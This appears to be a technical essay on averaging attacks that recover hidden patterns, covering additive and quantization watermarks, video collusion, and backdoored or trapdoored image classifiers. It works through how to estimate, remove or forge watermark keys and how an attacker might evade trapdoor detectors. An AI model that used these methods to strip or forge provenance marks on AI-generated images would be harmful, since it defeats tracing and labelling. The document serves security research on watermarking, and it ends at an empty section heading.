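# Averaging attacks on hidden patterns: from additive watermarks to classifiers with injected backdoors

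## Watermarks, backdoors and trapdoors: what is hidden and what an attacker sees

A digital watermark is a faint pattern added to an image, a recording or another signal so that a detector can recognise it later. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model and set off by a particular input pattern, called the trigger. Both depend on a secret, and an averaging attack is a simple way to try to uncover it. The attacker collects many samples that carry the secret and averages them, so that the differences between them cancel and what they share remains. Watermarking researchers know that this works on watermarks that add the same pattern to every image. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, suggested that it might also work on trapdoors, which are backdoors that the owner of a classifier plants to catch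 attackers.

The suggestion takes up one sentence of their paper, and they did not test it. Judging it takes some vocabulary from both fields.

### Watermarks and their keys

A watermarking scheme has an embedder, a detector and a secret key. The embedder takes an image and the key and returns a marked image that looks the same to a person. The detector takes an image and the key and reports whether the mark is present or, in schemes that carry a message, extracts the message. The mark must survive ordinary handling such as compression and denoising.

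The simplest kind of watermark is additive. It adds a pattern of random noise w to the pixels of the original image x, so the marked image is x + w. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) uses this scheme as its illustration. The pattern is also the key, and anyone who knows it can check an image by correlation, multiplying image and pattern pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The total is large if the image contains w and usually close to zero if it does not, because random noise is unrelated to the picture.

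Copyright owners use watermarks to trace illegal copies, and providers of generative AI use them to label what their models produce. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) describe a typical case in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*. A company that generates images on request writes each user's identity number into the images it delivers. Someone with the key can later tell who ordered an image. The attacker has a collection of marked images and wants to forge one particular user's number. Gesny and Giboulot assume that she knows everything about the system except the key, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography.

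They use this to define security. An attacker collects N marked images, estimates the key by any method, uses the estimate to embed a chosen message in a new image, and submits that image to the true detector. The scheme is secure for N images if having them lets her succeed no more often than chance. An averaging attack is one way to estimate the key. In *Watermarking Security Part One*, Cayre, Fontaine and Furon describe the underlying idea as leakage, meaning that the marked content an opponent observes reveals information about the key. The amount revealed can be measured using information theory.

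Gesny and Giboulot treat adversarial robustness as a separate problem. An attacker can also fool a detector without learning anything about the key, by adjusting a single image until the detector's neural network gives the wrong answer. Defending against this requires a more robust network, and hiding the key better does not help. Gesny and Giboulot also note that a common type of recent neural watermark, in which one network embeds the mark and another decodes it, has no secret key, so an attacker who knows the system can forge marks without estimating anything.

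### Classifiers, backdoors and trapdoors

A classifier takes an input x, for instance a photograph, and computes a score for every class it covers; the class with the highest score is its answer. Anyone who holds the model can also compute a gradient, which gives for each pixel how much a small change in that pixel would raise or lower a score. Attackers use gradients to find adversarial examples, inputs with a slight change that makes the classifier get them wrong. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks against which Zhang and colleagues tried their own defence, takes a single step:

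x′ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the true label y, and η is a small step size. The added term comes from the gradient at x, so a different photograph generally receives a different perturbation. Other attacks use the same perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed such "universal" perturbations, which make a classifier misread most of the images they are added to.

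A global perturbation is a single w such that x + w has the intended effect for almost every input x. An input-dependent, or local, perturbation differs for each input, giving x + w(x). Averaging many copies of w gives w, but the average of w(x) over many inputs may be close to zero.

A backdoor is a weakness that someone has planted in a classifier, whereas adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that are there without tampering. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) defines a backdoored model as one that agrees with a clean model on ordinary inputs but gives a fixed answer, chosen by the attacker, on any input that contains the trigger. In its example, an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to a self-driving car's training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but a yellow sticky note on a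 real one makes the car drive through the junction. Such attacks can require very few poisoned examples. Li and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition that needed 5 in a training set of 600,000 when the trigger was one particular instance, and 50 when it was a pattern such as a pair of glasses.

They write the usual trigger as

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where p is a pattern, m is a mask of zeros and ones that marks where the pattern goes, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Strictly speaking this is not x + w. The sticky note overwrites the pixels beneath it, so the change T(x) − x = m ⊙ (p − x) depends on what was there before. But m and p are the same for every image, and they are the secret. Averaging has as much to work with here as in the additive case, and perhaps more, since inside the mask all triggered images are identical.

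In the stop-sign example the person who plants the backdoor is the attacker. Shan and colleagues reversed the roles in 2019. In their defence the owner of a classifier M plants a pattern Δ for some class t, such that adding Δ to almost any input produces the answer t. Zhang and colleagues write the condition as

Pr[M(x + Δ) = t] ≥ 1 − μ

with μ a small constant. An attacker who looks for a slight change that turns her input into class t should then stumble on the shortcut that the owner has prepared, and the owner can recognise the result by the activity it causes inside the network. That is a trapdoor, and a classifier with one or more of them is a trapdoored classifier.

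### The analogy of 2020

Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative to the trapdoor that uses a watermark decoder to scatter many attractors over the input space. The gradients around each attractor point toward it, so an attacker who follows the gradient moves toward a nearby attractor, where a detector can identify the attack.

They described a trapdoor's structure as "global" and an attractor's as "random". A trapdoor is global because the same Δ works on nearly any input, whereas the definition of an attractor doesn't require a common pattern. They compared trapdoors to additive watermarks, which add a fixed pattern to any image, and attractors to informed embedding, where the change depends on the image. Their example of informed embedding was quantization index modulation (QIM), which moves each value to the nearest point of a grid that the message bit selects. A simple averaging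 attack can recover the fixed pattern of an additive watermark, so they inferred that "potentially there could be averaging attacks on trapdoor that exploit its global property".

The comparison of forms holds up well, since the trapdoored input x + Δ and the watermarked image x + w are the same expression. The other half of the comparison is weaker. The definition of an attractor doesn't require a common pattern, but a given set of attractors may still share one, and whether averaging would reveal it depends on how the attractors were built. The larger doubt is about what the attacker has access to.

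### Three questions for each case

An averaging attack can fail even when the secret is perfectly constant, and it can succeed and still gain the attacker little. For any scheme that hides a pattern it helps to ask:

1. What stays the same from one sample to the next?
2. Which samples can the attacker obtain?
3. What can she do with the secret once she has recovered it?

The form of the perturbation settles only what stays the same. On what the attacker can obtain, watermarking has a ready-made classification, which *Two Security Layers for Hierarchical Data Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (2016) summarises:

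| Name of the attack | What the attacker holds |
|---|---|
| Watermark-only | Several marked items |
| Known-message | Marked items and the message in each |
| Known-original | Marked items and their unmarked originals |
| Constant-message | Marked items that she knows to hide the same message, though not which one |

These positions differ greatly. If the watermark is additive, an attacker with a single original can subtract it from the marked copy to get w, without averaging. An attacker who can produce marked samples herself may be in an even stronger position. Gesny and Giboulot consider a neural watermark whose owner keeps only the last, linear layer of the decoder secret. If the decoder's internal vectors have L dimensions, the attacker marks L + 1 images with messages she chooses, runs them through the public part of the decoder, and solves a system of linear equations for the secret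 layer.

The most obvious reason to recover a watermark is to remove it. *Bayesian Watermark Attacks* (2012) describes an attacker with only marked data who estimates the key, reconstructs the watermark and removes it, leaving a copy that pirates can distribute. The same knowledge lets her forge the watermark onto unmarked material. Furon, in *Watermarking security*, also counts reading and overwriting hidden messages among an attacker's aims. With a trapdoor, the attacker would aim to evade detection. If she knew roughly what Δ looks like, she could search for adversarial examples that avoid it, and the owner's detector would miss them.

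*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) repeats an older observation that an attacker can break a watermark without knowing its secret carrier exactly. The carrier is the hidden pattern or direction that carries the message. The paper gives Gaussian-Shading and PRC, two watermarks for AI image generators, as cases where encryption does not help. Both encrypt the message but leave the carrier open, so an attacker can retrieve the encrypted message from a single image and mount an attack without decrypting it.

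A photo agency that marks its whole catalogue with one key publishes thousands of images of the form x + w, because watermarked images are meant to be distributed. The owner of a trapdoored classifier, however, publishes only the model or just lets people query it. She keeps Δ and every training input x + Δ secret, so an attacker starts with no samples to average.

The attacker can try to make examples containing Δ by computing adversarial examples against the model. If the trapdoor works, these will tend to contain something like Δ. Because she starts from her own images, she can subtract the originals exactly. This is the known-original position, which most attackers on watermarks don't have. But she can't be sure that the difference x′ − x has much to do with Δ, since it may mix the planted pattern with the classifier's ordinary weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues argue that a gradient-based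 attack might miss a trapdoor entirely, and they construct a model that meets the defence's training goals but doesn't lead such attacks into the trap. That argument is in some tension with their suggestion about averaging. When attacks miss the trapdoor, their output contains no information about Δ, but the defence also fails to detect them, so averaging the attacker's own adversarial examples is promising only to the extent that the defence works.

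With an ordinary backdoor, by contrast, the defender searches for the secret. The defender has triggered samples if the attacker poisoned a training set that the defender still holds, but not if the defender downloaded a finished model.

### An earlier attempt to join the two fields

Quiring and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers attacking watermarks and researchers attacking classifiers were solving the same problems without noticing each other's work. A two-class classifier f and a watermark detector g both take a vector and return one of two answers, so each divides the space with a boundary. Evading a classifier means finding the smallest change t for which f(x + t) gives the answer the attacker wants. Removing a watermark means finding the smallest t for which g(x̃ + t) reports no mark, where x̃ is the marked image. These are the same optimisation problem. Likewise, stealing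 a model by querying it corresponds to estimating a watermark by querying its detector, since in both cases the attacker tries to reproduce the boundary.

Quiring, Arp and Rieck, in *Forgotten Siblings*, a later version of the work, applied this to Broken Arrows, a watermark from a public code-breaking contest. They trained a neural network on 40,000 small images, half of them marked, as a substitute for the detector, then ran an adversarial-example attack on the substitute. The attack removed the mark from all 250 test images, so at least some techniques transfer from one field to the other. The average image quality (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 39 decibels) was comparable to reported results from the contest, although the best manual attacks on the scheme degraded the images less.

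In the later version, Quiring and colleagues list differences between the fields and state that reconstructing a watermark from a set of images, for example by averaging them, is unique to digital watermarking. They give no argument for this, but a plausible one is that the attacks in their scheme all query a classifier or detector and observe its answers, whereas averaging needs no detector, only samples that share a pattern. The classifiers they had in mind contained no planted pattern for averaging to recover, but a trapdoored classifier does, so their remark does not rule out what Zhang and colleagues proposed two or three years later.

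The watermarking scheme Broken Arrows keeps several patterns and picks one to suit each image, which makes it harder for an attacker to compare many images with the same mark. Quiring and colleagues listed this among the watermarking defences that could be adapted to machine learning, where the equivalent would be a group of classifiers, with one chosen according to the input. They noted that nobody had yet applied it to learning methods.

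## A fixed pattern added to every image

Averaging works best against an additive watermark x + w, where the same pattern w is added to every image x. Such watermarks usually use spread spectrum, a radio technique from the Second World War that resists jamming and hides a transmission by sending it at low power. *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (Cox, Kilian and colleagues, 1997) introduced the classical version for watermarking. A strong signal in a few pixels or frequencies would be visible and easy to filter out, so the embedder spreads a weak signal over many of them.

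### Embedding and detection

Suppose the owner of a set of 512-by-512-pixel photographs adds either +2 or −2 grey levels, on a scale of 256, to each pixel. A pseudo-random generator seeded with the secret key chooses the signs. A change of 2 levels is too small to see. The photographs themselves vary far more, say with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels at each pixel around the mean image, the pixel-by-pixel average of all photographs of that kind.

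The detector subtracts the mean image from an image y, correlates what remains with w, and averages over the P pixels:

score = (1/P) Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ) wᵢ + (1/P) Σ wᵢ²

Here μ is the mean image. If the mark is present, the second term is exactly 4. The products in the first term are positive or negative at random, so they mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of 50 × 2 / √P, or about 0.2 for an image of this size. A marked image scores about 4 and an unmarked one about 0, so a threshold of 2 is ten standard deviations from either. Cox and colleagues subtracted the original image before correlating, which works even better because it removes the first term, but detection also works without the original.

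The owner can do this with a single image because she knows the signs and can average over a quarter of a million pixels. Someone who doesn't know them has to work on each pixel separately, which takes many images.

### What the average contains

Write each marked image as yⱼ = w + μ + eⱼ, where eⱼ is whatever makes photograph j differ from the mean image and has standard deviation σ at each pixel. The average of n marked images is

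ȳ = w + μ + noise of standard deviation σ/√n

The pattern survives at full strength, because every image contributes the same w, while the differences between photographs shrink with the square root of n. The mean image survives too. An attacker who doesn't know it can average m unmarked photographs of the same kind and subtract the result. The mean image then cancels, at the price of some extra noise:

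variance of the estimate = σ² (1/n + 1/m)

*Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (Yang, Ci and colleagues, 2024) uses the same difference of two averages against recent image and audio watermarks. An attacker who has both a marked photograph and its original needs only that one pair, because subtracting one from the other also cancels e.

The correlation between the estimate and the true pattern is a convenient measure of success, with 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. For a pattern of ±a and a known mean image, the correlation equals 1/√(1 + σ²/(n a²)). The table gives its value for the ±2 pattern, both for unfiltered photographs (σ = 50) and after a filter has removed most of the picture (σ = 5).

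| Marked images averaged | Correlation, σ = 50 | Correlation, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| 625 | 0.71 | above 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |

The right-hand column matters in practice because filtering takes little computation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, while neighbouring signs in w are unrelated, so replacing each pixel by its difference from the average of the surrounding 5 by 5 block removes most of the picture but only one twenty-fifth of the pattern's energy. How far the spread falls depends on the photographs, and it falls least around edges and in textured areas. Reducing it from 50 to 5 cuts the number of images the attacker needs by a factor of 100.

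The attacker may not need a correlation near 1. She can scale her estimate to the strength of the original mark and subtract it from a marked image, which damages the picture no more than the owner did. The detector's score then falls to (1 − correlation) times its original value. If the threshold is half the original score, any correlation above 0.5 removes the mark, and in the unfiltered example she reaches that with 209 images. If she also knows from the algorithm that every pixel of w is +2 or −2, she can round each pixel of her estimate to the nearer value, which gets 84% of the signs right after 625 images and about 98% after 2,500.

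All these figures rest on assumptions that can fail:

- The photographs must be independent of one another. If they have something in common beyond the known mean image, averaging preserves that as well. A correlation of only 0.01 between the photographs at each pixel leaves a residue of about 5 grey levels however many the attacker collects, and without filtering her estimate never gets past a correlation of 0.37.
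- The pattern must sit in the same place each time. A random pattern that has moved by one pixel is unrelated to its former self, so if the images were cropped or resized in different ways after marking, the copies of w cancel just as the photographs do.
- The owner must use one key. With four patterns in equal use, the plain average is a blend, and its correlation with any one of them cannot exceed 0.5.

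Watermark designers also often make the pattern stronger where the picture's texture hides it. Averaging then recovers w multiplied by its average strength at each pixel, and the signs of the result are usually still a good estimate of the signs of w.

An attacker on a trapdoored classifier can subtract her own original images, so σ stands for the part of each adversarial perturbation that is unrelated to the planted pattern Δ. That part could be much smaller than 50 grey levels, or much larger relative to the amount of Δ that the attack picks up. If her attacks repeatedly exploit the same natural weaknesses of the classifier, the average will contain the perturbations that exploit them as well as Δ.

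### How much each image gives away

The 625 images in the table relate to a watermark's security level, which Cayre and colleagues define as the number of observations an attacker needs to estimate the key. For spread spectrum, they measure the leakage discussed earlier with Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an unknown number can be estimated from the data. The Cramér–Rao theorem gives the limit on accuracy: no unbiased estimate can have a variance smaller than the inverse of the Fisher information.

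For a fixed pattern in independent photographs with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread σ, each photograph contributes information 1/σ² about each pixel of w. After n photographs the limit on the variance is σ²/n, which is precisely the variance of the plain average. Within this model an attacker cannot do better than averaging unless she knows something more about w, for instance that it contains only two values. (The paper prints the information with an extra factor of 1/4. That must be a slip, since the plain average would then beat a limit that no unbiased estimate can beat.)

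Cayre and colleagues also treat watermarks that carry a message. The embedder has N_c secret patterns, which they call carriers, one for each bit of the message. It adds a carrier for a 0 and subtracts it for a 1:

w = (γ/√N_c) Σ a(ℓ) u(ℓ)

Here u(ℓ) is the carrier for bit ℓ, a(ℓ) is +1 or −1 according to the bit, and γ sets the overall strength. The carriers are secret and fixed, but w now changes with the message. If the messages vary at random, each carrier is added about as often as it is subtracted, so the average of the marked images tends to the mean image, with no trace of the key.

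An attacker who knows the messages can repair this easily. To find a carrier she reverses the sign of every image in which it was subtracted and then averages. Cayre and colleagues put the security level in this case at

N_c σ² / γ²

that is, the number of carriers times the ratio of picture power to watermark power. With one carrier and the numbers of the worked example this is 2500/4 = 625, the point at which the noise in the estimate is as large as the pattern. With 64 carriers sharing the same total strength it is 40,000.

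Cayre and colleagues conclude that the security level is about the same when the attacker doesn't have the messages, a result they call "quite surprising". They calculated it fully for one carrier and approximated it for several. It can be true because random signs cancel in the average but not in the spread. Marked images vary slightly more along the direction of a carrier than unmarked ones do, and they cluster on two sides of the centre. Blind source separation, a family of algorithms for pulling apart mixed signals, can find such directions. Simulations in the companion paper, *Watermarking security part two* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005), show how these algorithms help an attacker recover the carriers. She gets them in no particular order and with unknown signs, so she can't tell which bit each one carries or whether adding it means 0 or 1. She therefore can't read messages or write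 one of her choice, though she can still damage the mark.

If she also has the originals, she can subtract them from the watermarked images. The differences y − x are pure mixtures of carriers, and N_c of them with independent messages are enough to determine the space that the carriers span. Cayre and colleagues cite an algorithm that then separates the individual carriers, again up to order and sign, using somewhat more than N_c² pairs, or a little over 4,096 for 64 bits.

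Their comparison with the substitutive method shows that a constant key need not leak. In that method, the embedder extracts a string of bits from the image and overwrites some of them with the message, and the key is the list of positions. For example, a 64-bit message might overwrite 64 of 512 bits. If the image bits and the messages are both random, every position looks random to an attacker who sees only marked images, and no number of them reveals anything about the key. If the same message goes into every image, the 64 secret positions never change while the others do, so the attacker can identify them. If the messages differ but she knows them, about nine images are enough to find the positions. If she has the originals instead of the messages, about six images reveal nearly all the positions, though not their order.

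A trapdoor resembles the constant-message case, because there is no message whose variation would hide Δ.

Later work tried to stop spread-spectrum watermarks from leaking their secret carriers. *Kerckhoffs-based embedding security classes for WOA data-hiding* sorts schemes into four classes by what an attacker with only marked items can learn, and puts classical spread spectrum in the lowest, "insecurity". *Natural Watermarking* presents a variant that leaves the distribution of the images along the carriers unchanged, so an attacker who has only marked images cannot estimate the carriers. The classification paper also reports that its own Circular Watermarking, which prevents estimation of the key but ranks below the two strongest classes, is about as robust as classical spread spectrum.

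### Two kinds of averaging

So far, the contents have differed while the mark stayed the same, but the reverse is also common. To trace leaks, a film distributor gives each customer a copy of the same film with a different mark, and several customers may average their copies. Watermarking researchers call both situations collusion. In *New Intra-Video Collusion Attack Using Mosaicing*, Doërr and Dugelay call them type I (one mark in different contents) and type II (different marks in copies of one content).

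The arithmetic runs in opposite directions. If K customers average their copies x + w₁, x + w₂ and so on, the result is

x + (w₁ + … + w_K)/K

Averaging leaves the film unchanged because it is the same in all K copies, but it reduces each customer's mark to 1/K of its strength. The colluders get a nearly clean film and learn almost nothing about any individual mark. In type I, the attacker instead gets the mark, which she must still subtract from any image she wants to clean.

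The usual defence against type I is to make the mark depend on the content, so that there is no common pattern to estimate. Against type II, designers choose the set of marks so that a small coalition cannot erase all of them, and those left still identify at least one member without implicating an innocent customer. A seller who gives each buyer a differently modified copy of a classifier faces the same kind of coalition.

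With still images, a designer can sometimes pick an arrangement that her attackers are unable to exploit. She can't do this with video, because one film contains both many different pictures and many near-copies of the same picture.

### Fixed and fresh marks in video

In *Security Pitfalls of Frame-by-Frame Approaches to Video Watermarking*, Doërr and Dugelay (2004) examined systems that treat a film as a sequence of still images and mark each frame. A single pirated copy gives the attacker one marked image per frame, or 25 for every second of film.

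One design adds the same pattern to every frame. The owner can then average the frames and correlate once, even if a few frames are missing. But an attacker can also use averaging to estimate the pattern. She subtracts a blurred version of each frame from the frame itself, discards values so large that they probably come from edges, averages the rest over the film, and subtracts the result from every frame. This works better the more the scenes differ. In a static scene, every frame leaves the same residue of the picture, so averaging more frames doesn't improve the estimate.

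The other design generates a new pattern for every frame from the key and the frame number. The attacker then has no common pattern to estimate, but can replace each frame with the average of itself and its two neighbours. In a scene with little motion, the three frames are almost identical, so averaging barely changes the film. But it reduces each frame's own pattern to a third of its strength, which is below the usual detection threshold of one half.

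Doërr and Dugelay used five videos of 375 frames to test watermarks that add the same pattern to every frame and watermarks that add a new pattern to each frame. In all five, averaging neighbouring frames made the changing patterns undetectable but not the fixed one, while estimating and subtracting a common pattern made the fixed one undetectable but not the changing ones.

Averaging can also remove a fixed mark if the attacker first aligns the images by their scenery. For their mosaicing paper, Doërr and Dugelay made a film of 280 frames by sliding a window across a panorama, two pixels per frame. They lined the frames up by scenery, averaged them into one large picture, and cut it into frames again. The pattern stayed in the same place in every frame while the scenery moved, so aligning the scenery misaligned the copies of the pattern. The detector's score fell from 3 to almost 0 for both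 designs. This was an easy case because they had generated the movement themselves and knew it exactly, but it shows how much the result depends on what the attacker aligns.

A compromise is to keep a small pool of patterns and choose one at random for each frame. Doërr and Dugelay tried this with four patterns. Their detector checks every frame for all four and adds up the strengths of the matches, ignoring their signs. Averaging neighbouring frames only spreads the patterns across those frames, where the detector still finds them. Averaging the whole film yields a blend of the four. Subtracting that blend from a frame removes half of the pattern present but adds faint negative copies of the other three. Because the detector also counts these copies, the attack raised the detection score.

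The attacker can respond by sorting the estimates before averaging them. Doërr and Dugelay estimated a pattern from each frame, grouped similar estimates with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and averaged within each group. Unattacked videos scored between 2.4 and 3.0, and the threshold was 1.5. The attack lowered the scores of three of the five videos to between 0.3 and 0.7. The other two, which both include stretches with a static camera, stayed just above the threshold at about 1.6 and 1.7. The attack worked better on a news programme with commercial breaks, where they used 325 frames from different scenes. It recovered almost 90% of the watermark signal and lowered the score from 2.91 to 0.52.

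A classifier's owner who plants several trapdoors instead of one would be relying on a similar pool of patterns. An attacker who averaged all her adversarial examples would get a blend of those patterns, but she might be able to group the examples first. If the trapdoors were aimed at different classes, she could group them by target class.

Doërr and Dugelay then built a design with no groups to find. It mixes nine patterns in proportions that change smoothly from frame to frame, never repeat exactly, and average to zero over the film. Neighbouring frames carry nearly the same mark, so averaging them does little damage to it, and averaging the whole film recovers none of the patterns. But all the marks still lie in the nine-dimensional space that the patterns span. Doërr and Dugelay estimated this space by applying principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which a set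 of vectors mainly varies, to the per-frame estimates. Removing everything in the estimated space from every frame cut the score from 2.96 to 0.53. A larger pool of patterns makes the space harder to estimate, and a longer film makes it easier.

Each new design made the attacker's calculation more complicated, but the attacker could still estimate what stayed constant, whether a pattern, a pool of patterns, or the space they span. Doërr and Dugelay attribute this weakness to blind embedding, in which the mark is chosen without regard to the image. They suggest making two marks as similar as the frames that carry them. Near-identical frames would then share a mark, so averaging neighbouring frames would preserve it. Frames from different scenes would have different marks, so averaging them would not reveal a common pattern.

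## Watermarks that depend on the image: quantization and Broken Arrows

Quantization index modulation (QIM), Zhang and colleagues' example of informed embedding, changes each image differently, so an attacker who averages marked images may find no trace of the key. But the key usually stays the same from image to image, and it can show up in statistics other than the average.

### How quantization hides a bit

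Chen and Wornell introduced QIM in 2001. To hide a bit in a pixel, the embedder moves the pixel's value to the nearest point of one of two interleaved grids, one for each bit value. Suppose neighbouring points are 64 grey levels apart, with bit 0 at 32 and 160 and bit 1 at 96 and 224. This step would ruin a real photograph, but it keeps the numbers simple. To hide a 1, the embedder changes a pixel of 150 to 96 and a pixel of 170 to 224. The decoder reads the bit from the nearest point in either grid, so it doesn't need the original image, and it still gets the bit right if noise has moved the value by less than 32 levels.

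Some pixel values move up and others move down, depending on where they start. Suppose that the unmarked values at some pixel position are evenly spread between 64 and 192, with an average of 128. If every image carries a 1, three quarters of the values move to 96 and one quarter to 224. If every image carries a 0, one quarter move to 32 and three quarters to 160. The average is still 128 in both cases, so an attacker who subtracts the average of unmarked images from the average of marked ones gets zero.

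The changes don't always cancel. If values are evenly spread from 0 to 255, the average falls by about 16 levels for bit 0 and rises by about 16 for bit 1, because some values near the ends of the scale have their nearest grid point outside it and must move the other way. Halving the step cuts this shift to a quarter. With a fine grid, then, very little of it remains in the plain average, and to that extent Zhang and colleagues' contrast is correct.

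### Averaging a transformed value

Every value marked with a 1 leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 128, and every value marked with a 0 leaves 32. An attacker can bring this out by averaging a function that depends only on the remainder, such as

z(y) = exp(2πi · y/128)

where y is the marked value. This function places y on a circle of radius 1, at an angle of 360° × y/128, so values 128 apart land on the same point. Both 96 and 224 land at 270°, and both 32 and 160 land at 90°. The average of z over many images is therefore −i if they all carry a 1 and i if they all carry a 0. For unmarked values spread evenly between 64 and 192, the points go all the way round the circle and average to zero. For unmarked values with a bell-shaped spread of 50 grey levels, the average has a length of only about 0.05.

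If the bits vary at random, the points at 90° and 270° cancel, just as randomly signed carriers do in spread spectrum. The attacker can avoid this cancellation by dividing by 64 instead of 128. All four grid points then land at 180°, so the average is −1 regardless of the images.

This calculation is an illustration, not a published attack, but the general approach is old. Shterev (2004) compared two estimators for data received after watermarking. One used maximum likelihood, and the other used Fourier analysis, which breaks data into periodic components, as z does.

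### A secret shift of the grid

The scheme as described has no key, so anyone who knows the step can read or overwrite the bits. The usual remedy is dither, a secret shift d of the grid that differs from one pixel position to the next. Where d = 20, bit 1 is encoded as 116 or 244, and bit 0 as 52 or 180. Someone who doesn't know d can't tell which bit a value of 116 stands for.

If the owner uses the same shifts in every image, an attacker can average z over many images at a single pixel position. If the images all carry a 1 there, the average has an angle of about 326°. Subtracting the 270° that belongs to bit 1 leaves 56°, which corresponds to the secret shift of 20 grey levels. An attacker who doesn't know the bit has two candidates, a shift of 20 with bit 1 or a shift of 84 with bit 0.

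In this clean case she could read the same remainder from a single image. Averaging becomes useful once compression or other processing has disturbed the marked values. Noise with standard deviation s multiplies the length of the average by exp(−2π²s²/D²), where D is 128 or 64 depending on the version of z she uses. The table gives the typical error of the estimated shift after 100 images. An attacker who knows the bits can rotate the points for bit 1 by 180° before averaging, which lets her use D = 128. Otherwise she must use D = 64, which leaves both candidates for the shift.

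| Noise after marking (grey levels) | Error if she knows the bits | Error if the bits are random and unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 4.2 | no usable estimate |

Noise strong enough to protect the shift also makes the watermark harder for the owner to read. Her decoder misreads about 11% of single pixels with noise of 20 grey levels and about 29% with noise of 30, so she has to spread each bit over many pixels to read it reliably.

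### Estimating the dither from marked samples

Practical schemes often use distortion compensation, which moves each value only part of the way to its grid point to reduce the damage to the picture. If the embedder covers a fraction α = 0.6 of the distance and uses no dither, a pixel of 150 carrying a 1 moves to 117.6 instead of 96. Marked values then fall anywhere within 25.6 levels of their grid point, so a single value no longer reveals the shift.

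A marked value whose bit is known restricts the shift to an interval. Suppose the true shift is 20 and the attacker sees two marked values, 95 and 138, that she knows carry a 1. The first is possible only if the shift lies between −26.6 and 24.6, and the second only if it lies between 16.4 and 67.6, so the shift must lie between 16.4 and 24.6. Each further image can narrow this range, and its centre is a good estimate of the shift. After 50 images, the typical error of this estimate is about 0.7 grey levels, compared with about 2.4 for an estimate from the phase of the average. The error of the interval method shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images, while the error of the averaging method shrinks only with the square root of that number. Averaging copes better with noise, though, because one badly disturbed value can leave the intervals with no overlap.

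Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, in *Exploiting Security Holes in Lattice Data Hiding*, extended the interval method to work without knowing the messages. They use lattices, which are regular grids in several dimensions, so the embedder marks a block of n values together and the dither is a secret vector of length n. Each block carries one of p possible symbols. The attacker has marked blocks that share a dither, and knows the lattice and α but not the originals, the symbols or the dither.

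For a square grid with known symbols, they give the information that N blocks leak about each coordinate of the dither as

−ln(1 − α) + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

in natural units. With α = 0.6 and N = 50 this comes to about 4.4, which means that the range of plausible shifts has shrunk by a factor of roughly 80. In the example with a period of 128, that leaves about 1.5 grey levels.

Hiding the symbols from the attacker helps surprisingly little. As the number of blocks grows, the information she loses per coordinate approaches ln(p)/n. If each block hides one bit in ten values, this loss is 0.07, so her remaining range is only about 7% wider. But she can't tell which of p equally likely dithers is the right one (the two candidates above are the case p = 2). To do that, she would need to know something about the messages, such as how an error-correcting code links the symbols in different blocks.

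In principle the attacker could try every sequence of symbols and apply the interval method to each. With 50 blocks and four possible symbols there are about 10³⁰ sequences, so Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González build them up one block at a time:

1. Start with the first block and assign it an arbitrary symbol, since the ambiguity makes all choices equivalent.
2. Add the next block and extend each surviving sequence with every possible symbol.
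3. For each extended sequence, compute the region in which the dither would have to lie. If the region is empty, the sequence is impossible, and the attacker drops it.
4. Rank the other sequences by the size of their region, because a larger region means a more probable sequence. Drop those that are far less probable than the best one, and never keep more than 250.
5. After the last block, take the centre of the largest region as the estimate.

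They tested this on simulated Gaussian data, with the host signal a thousand times as powerful as the watermark, and plotted the error for up to 50 blocks. With a ten-dimensional square grid, α = 0.6 and four symbols, the attack was as accurate as an attack that knew the symbols. The error grew with more symbols because the search settled on a wrong sequence in about 5% of cases with seven symbols and about 10% with ten. Hexagonal and eight-dimensional lattices gave similar results.

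An attacker who has the dither can do more than damage the watermark. With distortion compensation she can undo the embedding. If q is the grid point toward which the embedder moved a value, the original is

x = (y − αq)/(1 − α)

In the example, (117.6 − 0.6 × 96)/0.4 gives back 150. The ambiguity doesn't matter, because all p candidate dithers give the same set of grid points. Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González tried this on a real photograph they had marked with an eight-dimensional lattice in the low-frequency coefficients of 8-by-8-pixel blocks. The marked picture had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 38.2 decibels relative to the original, and their reconstruction reached 55.9 decibels. When they rounded each pixel to the nearest whole number, they recovered the original exactly.

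These results come from one photograph, and the simulations include no noise after embedding, so they provide little evidence about heavily compressed images. But the attack needs few samples. In the model, the same dither recurs in every 8-by-8 pixel block, so a single 512-by-512 image, with its 4,096 blocks, could supply far more than 50 observations.

An attacker doesn't need the exact dither either. In the example with α = 0.6, marked values lie at most 25.6 levels from their grid point and the decoder tolerates 32, so an attacker whose estimate is within 6.4 levels of the true shift can read every undisturbed bit correctly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Defeating Lattice-Based Data Hiding Code Via Decoding Security Hole*, call this the decoding security hole. They found that the points that decode perfectly form a convex region with the secret dither at its centre, and used this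 to estimate the dither. They report that their method clearly outperforms earlier attacks, especially when the attacker has few observations.

### Marked values that reveal nothing

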